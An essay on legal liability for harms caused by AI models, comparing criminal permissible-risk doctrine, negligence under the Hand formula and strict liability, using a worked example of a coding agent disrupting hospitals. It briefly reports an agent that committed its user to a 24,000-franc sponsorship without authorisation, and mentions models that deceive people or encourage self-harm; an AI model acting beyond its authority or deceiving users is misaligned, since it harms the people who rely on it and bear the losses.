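The use of AI has since become more normal. Kızılırmak found in 2025 that simple AI systems were becoming part of daily life, although self-driving cars were still absent from most of the world. But widespread use does not show that people have accepted the risks. Kızılırmak gives the example of smartphone users, who seem to have accepted huge losses of privacy without any deliberate public debate. The public can also overestimate a risk, as when people fear flying more than driving.

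So Sachoulidou's objection still has some force. A person who uses a chatbot every day may know that it makes mistakes but has probably formed no opinion about whether the same model could help someone attack a hospital. Kızılırmak, who is generally sympathetic to the doctrine, concludes that it should apply much more narrowly until the risks are clearer, especially where life and health are at stake.

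### Punishing the release instead of the harm

A legislature could avoid many of these difficulties with an endangerment offence. Sachoulidou discusses making it a crime to release an AI system that has unlimited possibilities for learning but lacks sufficient safeguards. The prosecution would not have to prove that the release caused an injury. A court would consider what the developer did before the release, and it would matter much less that nobody could predict the model's later behaviour.

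Hilgendorf has proposed a version with an additional condition. As Kızılırmak describes it, placing a dangerous product on the market without adequate safety measures would be an offence, but the state could punish it only if bodily harm or significant property damage followed. The prosecution would not need to show that the developer could have foreseen that harm. A developer that tested its model properly would commit no offence, even if the model later caused harm.

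A 1971 alternative draft of the German criminal code offers an older model for this. It would have made companies' sale of mass-produced medicines without a testing agency's approval punishable by up to five years in prison, even if the medicine hurt nobody. The thalidomide trial had shown how hard it could be to convict people for the injuries a medicine caused.

Such offences also have problems:

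- **Defining adequate safeguards.** Somebody has to say what counts as adequate. Hilgendorf has suggested an approval procedure run by a body like the TÜV, the German technical inspection service. Kızılırmak fears that companies would then do only what was on the inspectors' checklist and reduce their own research.
- **Coverage.** An offence of placing products on the market would miss an individual who builds a harmful bot and spreads it online. It would presumably also miss internal deployment.
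- **Innovation.** Sachoulidou worries that the threat of prosecution would discourage developers from building systems that learn, although learning is what allows them to improve.
- **Expertise.** Most EU countries produce few AI systems, so Sachoulidou doubts that their legislatures know enough to write a good offence.

Hilgendorf himself questions whether the offence is necessary, because criminal law should be a last resort. Kızılırmak also reports a milder option from Ibold, who would fine companies for breaching the technical standards in the EU's AI Act. Sachoulidou favours legislation over leaving the question to existing law, but she does not endorse a particular offence.

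Hilgendorf's extra condition makes the offence less intrusive, since the state would not prosecute careless releases that did no damage. It also means that if two developers release equally unsafe models, only the one whose model happens to cause damage goes to prison. Waiting for the first victims seems especially hard to defend when the danger could kill many people. A simple ban on releasing such a model without adequate safeguards, as in the 1971 draft, would be more suitable.

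### Three national models

Giannini and Kwik compare Singapore, France and the United Kingdom. Sachoulidou reports that Giannini and Kwik want more refined legal rules, or more refined interpretations of existing ones, so that the law does not make scapegoats of people who had little control. The three countries take different approaches, and Kızılırmak sets out their provisions.

**Singapore** has an old offence of handling machinery so rashly or negligently that it endangers life, but "machinery" apparently does not include AI software. In 2018 a government review committee drafted two new offences, but said no change to the law was immediately necessary. One would punish people who make, alter or use a computer program so rashly or negligently that it endangers life or is likely to injure someone. The other would punish people who have a program under their care and knowingly fail to take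 reasonable steps when its output is likely to cause injury or danger. A program is under someone's care if they have lawful authority to use it, to stop its use or to direct how others use it. A 2021 Singaporean report suggested limiting new offences to high-risk situations instead of creating broad ones for every industry.

France changed its road traffic code in 2021 so that a driver is not criminally liable for offences committed while an automated system controls the car within its conditions of use. The driver must remain able to respond when the system signals them to take over. If the car injures or kills someone while the system is in control, the manufacturer can be criminally liable, but only if the prosecution proves fault.

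In 2022, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission proposed that the person in the driver's seat should not be criminally liable for how a car drives itself. This protection would apply only if the car was authorised and met all the required standards, and the person had switched on the self-driving function properly.

The French and British approaches mainly protect drivers, who cannot correct a machine's mistake in a fraction of a second and should not be legally required to. But they offer little guidance on how much care the manufacturer must take. French law still requires fault, so a French court would face the same questions about foreseeability and permissible risk as a German one.

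Neither approach transfers easily to foundation models. The French exemption depends on conditions of use that the system can detect, so that it can warn the driver when they end. A model that people use for legal research, programming and medical questions has no comparable boundary. The Singaporean draft fits better because it covers any computer program and the people who make it, and does not always require harm to have occurred. But the offence of failing to react would be weak against a developer that has published its model's weights.

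### From cars to foundation models

Most arguments for applying permissible risk to AI come from driving. A car has one main purpose, it can hit only what is near it, and the authorities have detailed accident statistics. The position of frontier developers differs in at least four respects.

Kızılırmak rejects any general weighing of AI's benefits and risks and wants a separate assessment for each application. But a frontier developer releases one model for thousands of applications. The doctrine permits only risks that are necessary for the benefit, so a model's benefits in medical research should not justify a danger that arises only when it has unsupervised access to hospital computers, if the developer could allow the first use and block the second.

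Open-ended use also makes more kinds of harm typical. For example, breaking into a bank's computers is an obvious danger with a coding agent but not with a car. The developer of a general model therefore has a weaker claim than a car manufacturer that nobody could have foreseen the harm, even though the model's individual actions are harder to predict.

Freezing the system also helps less with foundation models than with cars. Gless and Wohlers worry about cars that keep learning on the road. A foundation model normally runs with fixed weights until the developer updates it, so it already largely satisfies their rule. It can still surprise its developer because users give it a wide variety of requests and connect it to new tools.

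**Deliberate misuse.** Car manufacturers must already protect automated cars against hackers, and Kızılırmak extends this duty to AI developers. Developers should, for example, hire people to attack their systems before others do. No system is completely secure, so the risk that remains after such work can be permissible.

In principle the doctrine also covers a user who persuades a model to help with a crime. The user is guilty of the intentional offence, but the developer may have been negligent if its safeguards were poor. The risk is harder to measure than that of a lane-keeping system, because criminals look for ways around a model's safeguards and share what works. A low failure rate in testing may therefore be a poor guide to the failure rate a month after release, and a developer that relied on the earlier figure would soon exceed the permitted risk.

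Schuster's argument that automated cars lower everyone's risk beforehand does not carry over to coding agents. Pedestrians did not choose automated cars, but they benefit if the cars hit fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. A coding agent may make software cheaper and perhaps improve medicine in the long run, but it does not replace a greater danger that a hospital patient already faced.

This does not rule out permission, since some neighbours of von Bar's gasworks may have used no gas. But Kızılırmak says the scope for permissible risk should be minimal when a system endangers entirely uninvolved people, and larger when those at risk have knowingly accepted it. A developer could therefore expect more tolerance for errors that affect its own informed customers than for a computer worm that reaches strangers.

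**Very large harms.** Copies of a model share their faults, so many can fail at the same moment, whereas human drivers make their mistakes separately. Kızılırmak notes that a simultaneous malfunction of self-driving cars could disrupt a whole city, and distinguishes a chatbot that insults one user in an exceptional case from one that insults all its users at once.

The short period without criminal liability is much harder to justify in such cases, because it relies on a few early accidents to warn the manufacturer before many people are hurt. Early accidents could plausibly give that warning for a lane-keeping system that misreads some roadworks. But if a model's first serious failure could shut down hospitals across a country, there might be no useful warning, and the developer would need to have dealt with the danger before release. Learning from accidents gradually raised the standard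 of care for cars and vacuum cleaners, but it is not acceptable when a single accident could be a catastrophe.

The invented hospital example assumed a known chance of disruption, but a real developer would seldom know that chance for a new model. Schömig's scheme treats a large harm of unknown probability as unacceptable, so the developer could not defend a release by saying that nobody knew how likely the disaster was. It would first have to produce evidence that the probability was low, or limit the possible damage.

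## How does negligence law separate acceptable from unacceptable risk?

A hospital that has lost money can sue the developer in negligence without waiting for a prosecutor. But if the developer took reasonable care, the hospital recovers nothing, however large its loss. Negligence law therefore has its own rule of permissible risk, which one American judge expressed as a formula.

### The Hand formula

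In January 1944 a barge loaded with flour broke loose in New York Harbor while a tug's crew were moving the lines of a row of barges. It drifted into a tanker, and the tanker's propeller tore a hole in the barge, which sank. The barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier, so nobody was on board to notice the leak and call for help.

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner of a barge that broke away was partly to blame for the resulting damage. Under his test, the owner was careless if the burden of taking precautions was smaller than the probability of the barge breaking away multiplied by the damage it would do or suffer. Keeping someone on board during working hours was a small burden compared with the risk in a crowded wartime harbour, so Hand found the owner partly at fault.

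Lawyers and economists now usually apply the formula to one precaution at a time. The defendant must take a precaution if:

cost of the precaution < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm

In the invented hospital example, safeguard A costs $5 million a year and prevents $12 million of expected loss (0.6% of $2 billion), so a developer that leaves it out is negligent. Safeguard B costs $6 million and prevents only $4 million (0.2% of $2 billion), so the developer may leave it out.

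The result depends on testing the safeguards separately. Together they cost $11 million and prevent $16 million of expected loss, so a claimant's lawyer might present them as a package that any careful developer would have bought. But A accounts for most of the benefit. Adding the developer's spending to the victims' expected loss shows why the formula stops at A:

| Safeguards | Developer's spending | Victims' expected loss | Total per year |
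|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $20 million | $20 million |
| A | $5 million | $8 million | $13 million |
| A and B | $11 million | $4 million | $15 million |

The victims bear the remaining loss, which averages $8 million a year. In most years the hospitals would lose nothing, but about once in 250 years they would lose $2 billion and have no negligence claim against the developer.

### How firm is the answer?

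The formula's result for safeguard B could easily change. If a disruption also kills patients, the court has to put a value on their lives. The developer must install B once the total loss exceeds $3 billion, because 0.2% of $3 billion is $6 million. At $10 million per death, which is close to the figures American regulators use, a hundred deaths would add $1 billion and reach that threshold. A small error in the probability could also change the result, and nobody can measure a new model's risk finely enough to rule one out. If the true chance of a disruption after A is 0.6% and B still halves it, B's expected benefit equals its cost.

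Juries seldom do this calculation. Under California's standard negligence instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, jurors consider how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. A jury might well think a careful company would have spent another $6 million to halve the danger to hospitals. The formula describes how judges and economists reason about care better than it predicts what a particular jury will decide.

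English judges have sometimes disregarded the cost of precautions. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit out of the ground struck a woman in the street. Balls had left the ground only about six times in thirty years, and the House of Lords held that the club had not been negligent. Lord Reid considered how likely an injury was and how serious it might be, but he did not think the difficulty of preventing it should count. He said that if people could not play cricket there without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. On that approach, a developer could not defend a substantial risk to hospitals by proving that safeguard B was expensive. It would have to persuade the court that 0.4% a year was too small to worry about, which is hard when the possible harm is so large.

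### Custom

American courts also generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards, customs and best practices as strong evidence of negligence, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. If most developers of coding agents had installed safeguard B, a developer that stopped at A would struggle to defend that choice, whatever it had calculated. A jury could reasonably suspect that the developer had missed something about the risk that its competitors knew.

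A defendant can follow industry custom and still be negligent. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast. With working radios, the captains would have received a weather warning, but few tug owners supplied them. Judge Learned Hand still held the owners liable, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device.

Custom is an unreliable guide in frontier AI because it consists of the habits of a few competing companies. Van der Merwe and his co-authors worry that one company's irresponsible practices could weaken the others' incentives to be careful. If several developers cut their testing to release models sooner, short testing would become the custom. A court that followed *The T.J. Hooper* could still find them all careless, but it would need an expert willing to say so.

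### The case for negligence

Most scholars of AI liability want to replace or supplement negligence with something stricter. Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, defends negligence as the main basis for suing foundation model developers, although he thinks courts need to extend it.

One of his reasons is its reach. The duty of care applies to risky conduct of any kind, whereas products liability covers only products that someone has sold or distributed. He describes several cases in which nobody has:

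- An insider steals a model's weights from a developer with poor security and uses the model to kill many people.
- A developer sends a model to the government for classified testing without reasonable precautions, and a foreign adversary intercepts it.
- A developer uses an unreleased model to sell chatbot subscriptions on message boards. The model confirms a man's psychotic delusions about his brother, and the man attacks him.

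Judges sometimes refuse to hold a defendant responsible for someone else's crime, but they refuse less often when the defendant let the criminal get hold of something very dangerous. In 2008 the Florida Supreme Court held that an organisation keeping anthrax must guard against theft by someone who might kill with it. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon seems comparable.

Products liability applies less clearly to openly released models. A company that publishes a model's weights to promote its other business may count as a commercial distributor, but a company with no commercial motive almost certainly does not. Negligence applies to both unless a court makes an exception.

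*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) defends general rules of this kind more broadly. Legislatures that write statutes for a new technology must guess how it will develop, and the largest companies tend to influence what they write. Dickinson would therefore leave most new problems to long-standing tort, contract and criminal law. Ramakrishnan has less confidence in the courts alone and also wants regulation before harm occurs.

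#### Can the release itself be negligent?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, believes negligence law fails where frontier AI is most dangerous. In Ramakrishnan's account of his argument, courts ask which further precaution the defendant should have taken. If a model misbehaves in a way that current science cannot predict or prevent, no such precaution exists, so the court cannot find the developer negligent.

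If a truck driver takes a much longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier, he exposes more pedestrians to danger. Few judges would let a jury find him negligent because the view was not worth the added risk. They would consider how carefully he drove but treat the amount of driving as his choice.

Ramakrishnan replies that a court can treat the release of a model as the careless act. In 2014 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Society tolerates the risk of scenic drives, but he sees no similar tolerance for releasing a model despite a significant risk of harmful behaviour. He thinks a developer that told a jury it could not reduce an egregious danger would invite punitive damages.

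On this view, keeping the hospital agent off the market is one more precaution to weigh. It would prevent $8 million of expected loss a year and cost the developer $5 million in annual profit. The release looks careless if that profit is its only benefit, but customers may value the agent at more than they pay for it, and other people may benefit as well. If those additional benefits exceed $3 million a year, the formula allows the release.

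Ramakrishnan is right that the law permits this reasoning, but courts may not use it often. The Pennsylvania ruling concerned a drug that nobody should take. A court would have to go much further to find that a popular and mostly harmless agent should never have gone on sale.

#### Benefits to other people

Much of Ramakrishnan's argument depends on external benefits, which are benefits of an activity that go to people who neither carry it out nor pay for them. For example, a model that helps researchers find a drug may benefit patients who have never used the model, and its developer will receive only a small part of that value.

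Suppose a developer is deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Many people need this information, but a few might use it to harm themselves. Under a negligence rule, the developer is liable only if its decision to provide the information was unjustified, so its interests roughly match the public's. Ramakrishnan fears that a developer liable for every resulting injury would make its model refuse far too often.

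The result of this weighing can also change over time. A model that is unusually good at finding security flaws may be too dangerous to publish while few others can match it. Once attackers have equally good models, publishing it might help defenders more than attackers. Negligence law can account for that change without a new rule.

These benefits are difficult to prove. A hospital can document its losses, but nobody can say with much confidence how much a general-purpose model was worth to millions of people. Developers will give high estimates, and a jury has no good way to check them.

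Ramakrishnan worries more that legal costs and wrong verdicts will make developers too cautious. He suggests that judges should perhaps dismiss many claims about misuse early, sometimes by ruling that the developer owed no duty of care. Judges already rule this way for car dealers, who have no duty to check that their customers hold a driving licence. But a no-duty ruling protects careless defendants along with careful ones, which makes it a cruder kind of permission than the German doctrine.

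He argues mainly from deterrence and the public good. He accepts that fairness between the victim and the developer matters, but thinks aggregate harms and benefits may matter more when the possible harm is as large as a biological catastrophe. This is a reasonable way to choose a rule of conduct, but it does not explain why the hospitals in particular should bear the remaining $8 million.

#### Very large harms

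The formula can require a great deal of spending when the possible harm is enormous. Ramakrishnan imagines a catastrophe that would cost $200 billion and a developer with three levels of safety to choose from:

| Safety level | Cost | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1%, down from 2% |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% |

Moving from the advanced to the comprehensive level of protection costs an extra $150 million and lowers the expected loss by $800 million, so a reasonable developer would do so. The developer in the example has only $5 billion in assets and could not pay for the catastrophe. It still has a reason to buy the better protection, because a jury that finds it careful will not make it pay anything. That reason weakens if the developer doubts that a jury would recognise its efforts after a disaster.

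### Harms without a remedy

Negligence law mainly protects people's bodies and property. Ramakrishnan shows that this leaves a gap in remedies, which he calls a "remedial black hole", when a carelessly developed model harms someone's finances or peace of mind.

**Economic loss.** Suppose a model acting as a sales agent defrauds a customer because its developer failed to test it. If the customer loses money but suffers no injury or property damage, they probably can't recover from the developer in negligence, because they have no special relationship with it. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court rejected a lender's negligence claim for this reason. The lender had lost money by relying on a report that accountants had carelessly prepared on a client's finances. Ramakrishnan says the law views the developer much as it would a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and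 seems to give investment tips. The trader owes nothing to people who follow the parrot's advice.

This gap affects the hospital example too. Part of the $2 billion loss might fall on suppliers and others who lose income while the hospitals are closed. They would normally have no claim, because the agent has not damaged anything they own. If their losses came to $1 billion, safeguard A would still prevent $12 million of expected harm a year, but it would save the developer only $6 million a year in expected damages, barely more than its $5 million cost. The developer would then have a much weaker financial reason to install it.

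A chatbot that talks to a child in a highly sexualised way may cause severe distress without physical injury. American courts allow negligence claims for distress alone only in narrow circumstances, such as when someone sees a close relative killed. They rarely allow them in relationships like that between a seller and a customer. In 2011 a New Jersey appeals court found that a restaurant that had served meat to vegetarians owed them no duty to avoid causing emotional distress.

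**Loss of liberty.** A shop might use a model to identify and detain shoplifters. If it locks in an innocent customer, negligence law generally offers no remedy, because most common-law courts protect people only against deliberate false imprisonment.

Ramakrishnan's first proposed reform is a richer duty of care. Developers would have to take reasonable care not to create and release agents that do things that would be intentional torts or crimes if a human did them. The defrauded customer could then sue, but would still have to show that the developer had been careless.

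He rejects broader duties. A general duty not to cause emotional distress could make a developer liable for retiring a chatbot that users had become attached to. A general duty not to enable fraud could expose a programming teacher to a lawsuit whenever a former pupil cheated someone online.

His strongest argument for the narrower duty is that the developer made the agent and its harmful tendencies. In 2023 New York's highest court allowed a claim that an investment bank had negligently supervised an employee who defrauded an outsider, although the loss was purely financial. The bank knew, or should have known, that this employee might commit fraud. A developer whose tests show that its model deceives people is in a similar position, except that it created the model, while the bank only hired the employee.

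He also argues that developers have promised governments to guard against such behaviour and should not be able to deny responsibility later. This argument is less persuasive, as he partly concedes, because most victims will never have heard of the promises or relied on them.

The comparison with human wrongs would cause some difficulty in borderline cases. Fraud requires a person to know that a statement is false or not care whether it is true. A customer may lose the same amount whether a sales agent misleads her strategically or makes something up, but only the first resembles fraud. Ramakrishnan argues that an AI agent can have intentions in the relevant sense if it pursues goals. Courts would still need a way to tell which false statements served a goal.

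### Proving that the developer was careless

A claimant who does have a remedy must prove a breach, and the developer will hold most of the evidence. She may also struggle to find an expert. Ramakrishnan points out that many independent testers used to work for the frontier developers, may still own shares in them and depend on them for access to their models. He expects that victims of the worst misbehaviour will usually find enough evidence in the end. But the expense and uncertainty lower the settlement they can get, and may stop some from suing.

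Ramakrishnan's second reform would let a jury infer breach when a model plainly malfunctions. It borrows from an existing negligence doctrine, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer carelessness from the kind of accident that usually results from carelessness. If a model encourages a user to commit suicide, for example, the victim's family could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The jury could still find for the developer. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had taken reasonable care.

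Courts would have to decide what counts as a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests several tests, such as whether the behaviour would be a crime or intentional tort if a human did it, or whether it violates a clear safety expectation. A medical chatbot malfunctions when it invents plainly false information, but not when it suggests a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong.

He calls a clear malfunction a powerful indication of negligence, but whether it is one depends on how much safer careful developers are and how common they are. In the hospital example, a disruption is only two and a half times as likely without safeguard A as with it. The chance that a developer whose agent caused a disruption was careless is about 71% if half of all developers leave out A, and about 38% if a fifth do.

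A popular model also has so many conversations that even a very careful developer should expect a few terrible ones. The milder version of the reform seems justified, since the developer has the records and can explain what it did. The stronger version would sometimes make developers pay for residual risk because they could not convince a jury that they had been careful, and would bring negligence close to strict liability.

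Even if a court decides that the developer should have installed safeguard B, the hospital must also prove causation by showing that B would probably have prevented the disruption. It cannot do so without more evidence, because B would have prevented only half of the disruptions that occur with A alone. Weil sees the difficulty of proving causation as another reason to abandon negligence law for AI harms, because it is so hard to trace what happens inside a model.

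Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the rules on proving causation when those rules would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a patient fell fatally ill after taking an overdose of a prescription drug. A federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. On that reasoning, the hospital's claim could reach a jury. But not every court relaxes the rules this way, and with a 50% chance, a judge could easily dismiss the case.

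### Why a developer might prefer not to know

Thorough testing gives a developer evidence of its care, but it also creates documents that a claimant can use. They may show that the model was capable of causing the harm and that the company knew about the danger, which could lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan warns that liability therefore discourages developers from investigating risks and disclosing what they find. Manufacturers of toxic chemicals have long had the same incentive.

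Criminal law creates a similar incentive to stay ignorant, but Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is especially serious for frontier AI. Most of the expertise is inside the companies, so society depends on them to discover dangers that nobody yet understands. Regulators in other risky industries can demand tests and reports, but he considers the oversight of foundation models much too weak to counteract the incentive.

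The incentive can also affect how a developer releases a model. If a criminal uses a model running on the developer's computers to attack a hospital, the developer's logs may contain evidence of it, but if he uses a downloaded copy, the hospital may never learn which model was involved. A developer could therefore reduce its risk of liability by publishing the weights, although that is usually more dangerous. Negligence law partly offsets this incentive because a jury may find the publication itself unreasonable, but the hospital still has to identify the model.

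Ramakrishnan suggests several changes that legislatures could make:

- A developer that has wrongfully injured someone would pay extra damages if it had failed to discover and disclose the incident, or had not taken reasonable steps to do so.
- It would also pay extra if it had not employed competent, independent investigators.
- After a catastrophe, directors and officers could be personally liable if the company had employed no such investigators.
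- They could also be personally liable if the company had omitted a safety measure that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented the catastrophe.

The last proposal would give custom much more force, since a single careful competitor could set the standard. It might also make companies reluctant to tell one another about their safety measures. Ramakrishnan doubts that any of these changes would be enough. In 2024 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature and that tort law was the better way to govern AI. He now considers regulation urgent, because dangerous capabilities are emerging while AI safety remains poorly understood.

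His warning about incentives is convincing, but it does not show how strongly developers respond to them. A company also has reasons to test, such as avoiding accidents and being able to prove that it took care. Those reasons are probably stronger for common failures that customers would notice than for rare dangers that might never come to light.

### Other standards of care

Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, writing about automated vehicles, object that negligence would turn lawsuits into costly arguments about obscure engineering failures. Ramakrishnan thinks this exaggerates how much courts need to know. When an employee injures someone, a court can look at how the employer trained and supervised the employee without understanding how the employee's brain works. It can likewise examine a developer's tests, release decisions and accident rates without explaining each calculation inside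 the model.

Yao (2026) argues in *Acting with AI* that even if everyone can foresee that agents will sometimes misbehave, this does not tell a court how to divide the blame between the developer and the user. In one incident that the *New York Times* reported, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight it agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, an expense he had not authorised.

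Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard under which developers would have to build in four features:

1. The agent asks for confirmation before it does anything high-risk, such as spending a large sum or taking an irreversible step.
2. It shows its sources and its uncertainty when people may rely on its advice.
3. It checks during long tasks that it is still pursuing the user's goal.
4. The developer or deployer keeps records that nobody can secretly alter.

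Judges and juries could check for these features more easily than they could estimate a probability. The records would also help with proof, since a court could hold missing logs against whoever should have kept them. But the first feature mostly protects the user. A user in a hurry may approve a step that endangers a hospital, and a criminal user certainly would. The standard also would not cover weak security around a model's weights. If an agent abandons the user's goal altogether, Yao would apply strict products liability to the developer instead of negligence.

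Another approach treats AI developers as professionals. Ramakrishnan cites Bryan Choi's *AI Malpractice* (2024) and Chinmayi Sharma's *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025) as suggesting a standard of care modelled on the one for doctors. In medical cases, courts usually ask whether a doctor followed the accepted practice of competent colleagues. Custom therefore carries far more weight than in ordinary negligence, and jurors do not have to decide a technical dispute by themselves.

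In the hospital example, the result under a professional standard depends on what other developers do. If competent developers all install safeguard B, a developer that leaves it out is careless, even though B costs more than it saves. If respected developers disagree about B, either choice may be acceptable. If they all leave out even safeguard A, the developer may escape liability for a risk that is unreasonable under the Hand formula.

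Medicine is better suited to a professional standard of care than frontier AI because it has licensing bodies, a long record of treating similar patients and a large profession from which to draw experts. Frontier AI is developed by a few companies whose employees work on one another's parts of the same model, and engineers have no licence to lose if they are careless. A professional standard might become useful if independent bodies developed one. Until then, courts would be judging these companies mostly by the companies' own practices.

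## What would strict liability change?

In the hospital example, a developer that has installed safeguard A satisfies negligence law and keeps its $5 million annual profit. The hospitals bear the remaining losses, which average $8 million a year. Strict liability would move those losses to the developer, and the hospitals would no longer have to show that anyone was careless. The developer would then have to decide whether the agent was still worth releasing.

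### Abnormally dangerous activities

The American rule comes from an English case, *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868). A mill owner had a reservoir built, and the water broke through disused shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had not been careless himself, but the House of Lords made him pay. American courts have cited the case heavily, though not always favourably, according to Open Casebook's *Strict Liability (For Animals and Abnormally Dangerous Activities)*.

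Judges now usually start from the Restatements of Torts, in which the American Law Institute summarises the law of the states. Section 520 of the Second Restatement (1977) lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous:

1. There is a high risk of some harm to other people, their land or their belongings.
2. The harm is likely to be great.
3. Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk.
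4. The activity is not in common usage.
5. The place is unsuitable for it.
6. Its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

Courts weigh the factors together but usually begin with the third. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical had leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago, and a railway company sought to hold the chemical's manufacturer liable without proving carelessness. Judge Richard Posner rejected strict liability, reasoning that careful handling can prevent such leaks and that negligence law is enough when care can prevent the harm.

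Section 20 of the Third Restatement replaced the six factors with two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. The test no longer considers the activity's value to the community.

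Strict liability and permissible risk both deal with the danger that remains after everyone has taken due care. Nobody can reasonably remove this danger. Under the German doctrine, that helps to excuse the person who created it, but under section 520 it is a reason to make that person pay. According to the official commentary on the third factor, quoted in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson, 2024), a person may be "socially justified" in going ahead but must do so "at his peril, rather than at the expense of the innocent person". Because the German doctrine concerns blame and section 520 concerns payment, a developer could meet every condition for a permitted risk and still owe the hospitals $2 billion.

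The sixth factor makes this distinction less clear. A court that thinks an activity valuable enough may go back to negligence, which leaves victims to bear the losses from something that benefits everyone. *Just Strict Liability* criticises this reasoning because, if strict liability is only a policy tool, judges can classify the businesses they favour as ordinarily dangerous and so subsidise them through a lenient negligence rule. In the hospital example, the hospitals would pay a subsidy of $8 million a year.

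### Would frontier AI qualify?

Henson believes that some uses of AI already satisfy section 520. Her main example is a program that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that it selected Black patients too rarely. The program predicted future medical costs instead of illness, and Black patients had historically spent less on care. Without the bias, the Black share of the selected patients would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. In Henson's view, three factors favour strict liability: the risk is high, the harm is severe and reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk.

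The example does not support the third of these very well. After the researchers told the manufacturer about the problem, they worked with it to change what the program predicted, and the measured bias fell by 84%. Henson treats the other 16% as unavoidable but does not show that further work could not have reduced it. A manufacturer that never checked for such an obvious problem might also have been careless. A foundation model is a better example, because nobody yet knows how to rule out serious misbehaviour.

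The requirement that an activity be uncommon may be the larger obstacle. The Third Restatement's commentary treats gas mains and power lines as common because they reach most homes, even if a single company runs them. A model with many millions of users seems more like a gas main than a store of dynamite, even though only a few companies train frontier models. Henson would drop this factor for AI. She argues that people often do not know when AI is affecting them, so widespread use does not show that they have accepted the risk.

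Ramakrishnan sees two further problems. Dangerous capabilities will probably spread to many more developers, which would make them common too. Courts have also generally refused to apply the rule to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them. Selling guns, for example, does not count as abnormally dangerous, because the danger comes from what buyers do with them. This reasoning would give more protection to a developer that publishes a model's weights than to one that runs a dangerous model inside the company, even though publication may be riskier.

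A legislature could remove all these obstacles by statute, as the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes in a model bill.

### The decision to release

A developer that can pay for all the harm it causes would choose the same safeguards under strict liability as under negligence, so it would install A and leave out B. But with A, it would earn $5 million a year and pay an average of $8 million a year in damages. It would lose an average of $3 million a year, so it would not release the agent.

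Whether this is a good result depends on the agent's external benefits:

| External benefits per year | Net value of the release to society | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $5m + $1m − $8m = −$2 million | Release | No release |
| $10 million | $5m + $10m − $8m = $7 million | Release | No release |

If the external benefits are $1 million, strict liability prevents a release that would cost society a net $2 million a year. If they are $10 million, it prevents a release that would bring society a net gain of $7 million a year. The developer makes the same decision in both cases because it receives none of the external benefits.

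The developer could sometimes avoid this problem by raising its prices. If customers would pay another $3 million a year for the agent, the developer could cover its damages and release it. Strict liability prevents a worthwhile release only when too much of the benefit goes to people the developer cannot charge.

Some judges have seen no problem here. In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), sparks from a traction engine set fire to a haystack, and the engine's owner had to pay although he had not been careless. Lord Justice Bramwell said that a dangerous machine that does not earn enough to pay for the damage it does is "mischievous to the public" and ought to be suppressed. He would presumably have kept the coding agent off the market in both cases. Nine years earlier, von Bar had defended gasworks because society needed them, but he was writing about criminal law, and the owner of a lawful gasworks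 can still be made to pay for damage from its explosions.

#### Weil's argument

Economists distinguish how carefully someone does something from their activity level, which is whether and how much they do it. A truck driver's decision to take a scenic route is a choice about activity level. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, argues that negligence law mostly ignores such choices. He expects courts to check whether an AI company used well-established safety techniques, but not whether anyone should have built such a system given how little people know about making it safe.

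Strict liability would leave that judgement to the developer, which has a reason to judge carefully because it pays for the harm. Weil thinks this matters most for bystanders. Dissatisfied users can switch to a competitor, but a hospital harmed by another company's agent has no such influence over the developer.

Weil also argues that strict liability can work while experts disagree about the risks, whereas a regulator has to settle on a view of them before writing rules. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, warned in *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that judges without technical expertise could push AI development in unintended directions. Weil replies that strict liability relies on the companies' expertise instead.

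But a developer acts on its own estimate of the risk. After installing A, it would release the agent if it thought the yearly chance of a disruption was below 0.25%, because it would then expect to pay less than $5 million in damages. If the true chance is 0.4%, strict liability will eventually compensate the hospitals, but it will not have prevented the release. Disagreement about risk is therefore a bigger problem for Weil's argument than he suggests, especially where the first accident could be a catastrophe.

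#### Ramakrishnan's replies

Ramakrishnan replies that a court can treat the release itself as careless. He also has found no case in which a developer defended a model's dangerous behaviour by saying that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. The developers have all said that they took reasonable precautions. This is some evidence that developers find the defence unattractive, but the lawsuits so far mostly concern chatbots and vulnerable users, where precautions are fairly easy to name. Developers might still use the defence in a lawsuit over a novel failure.

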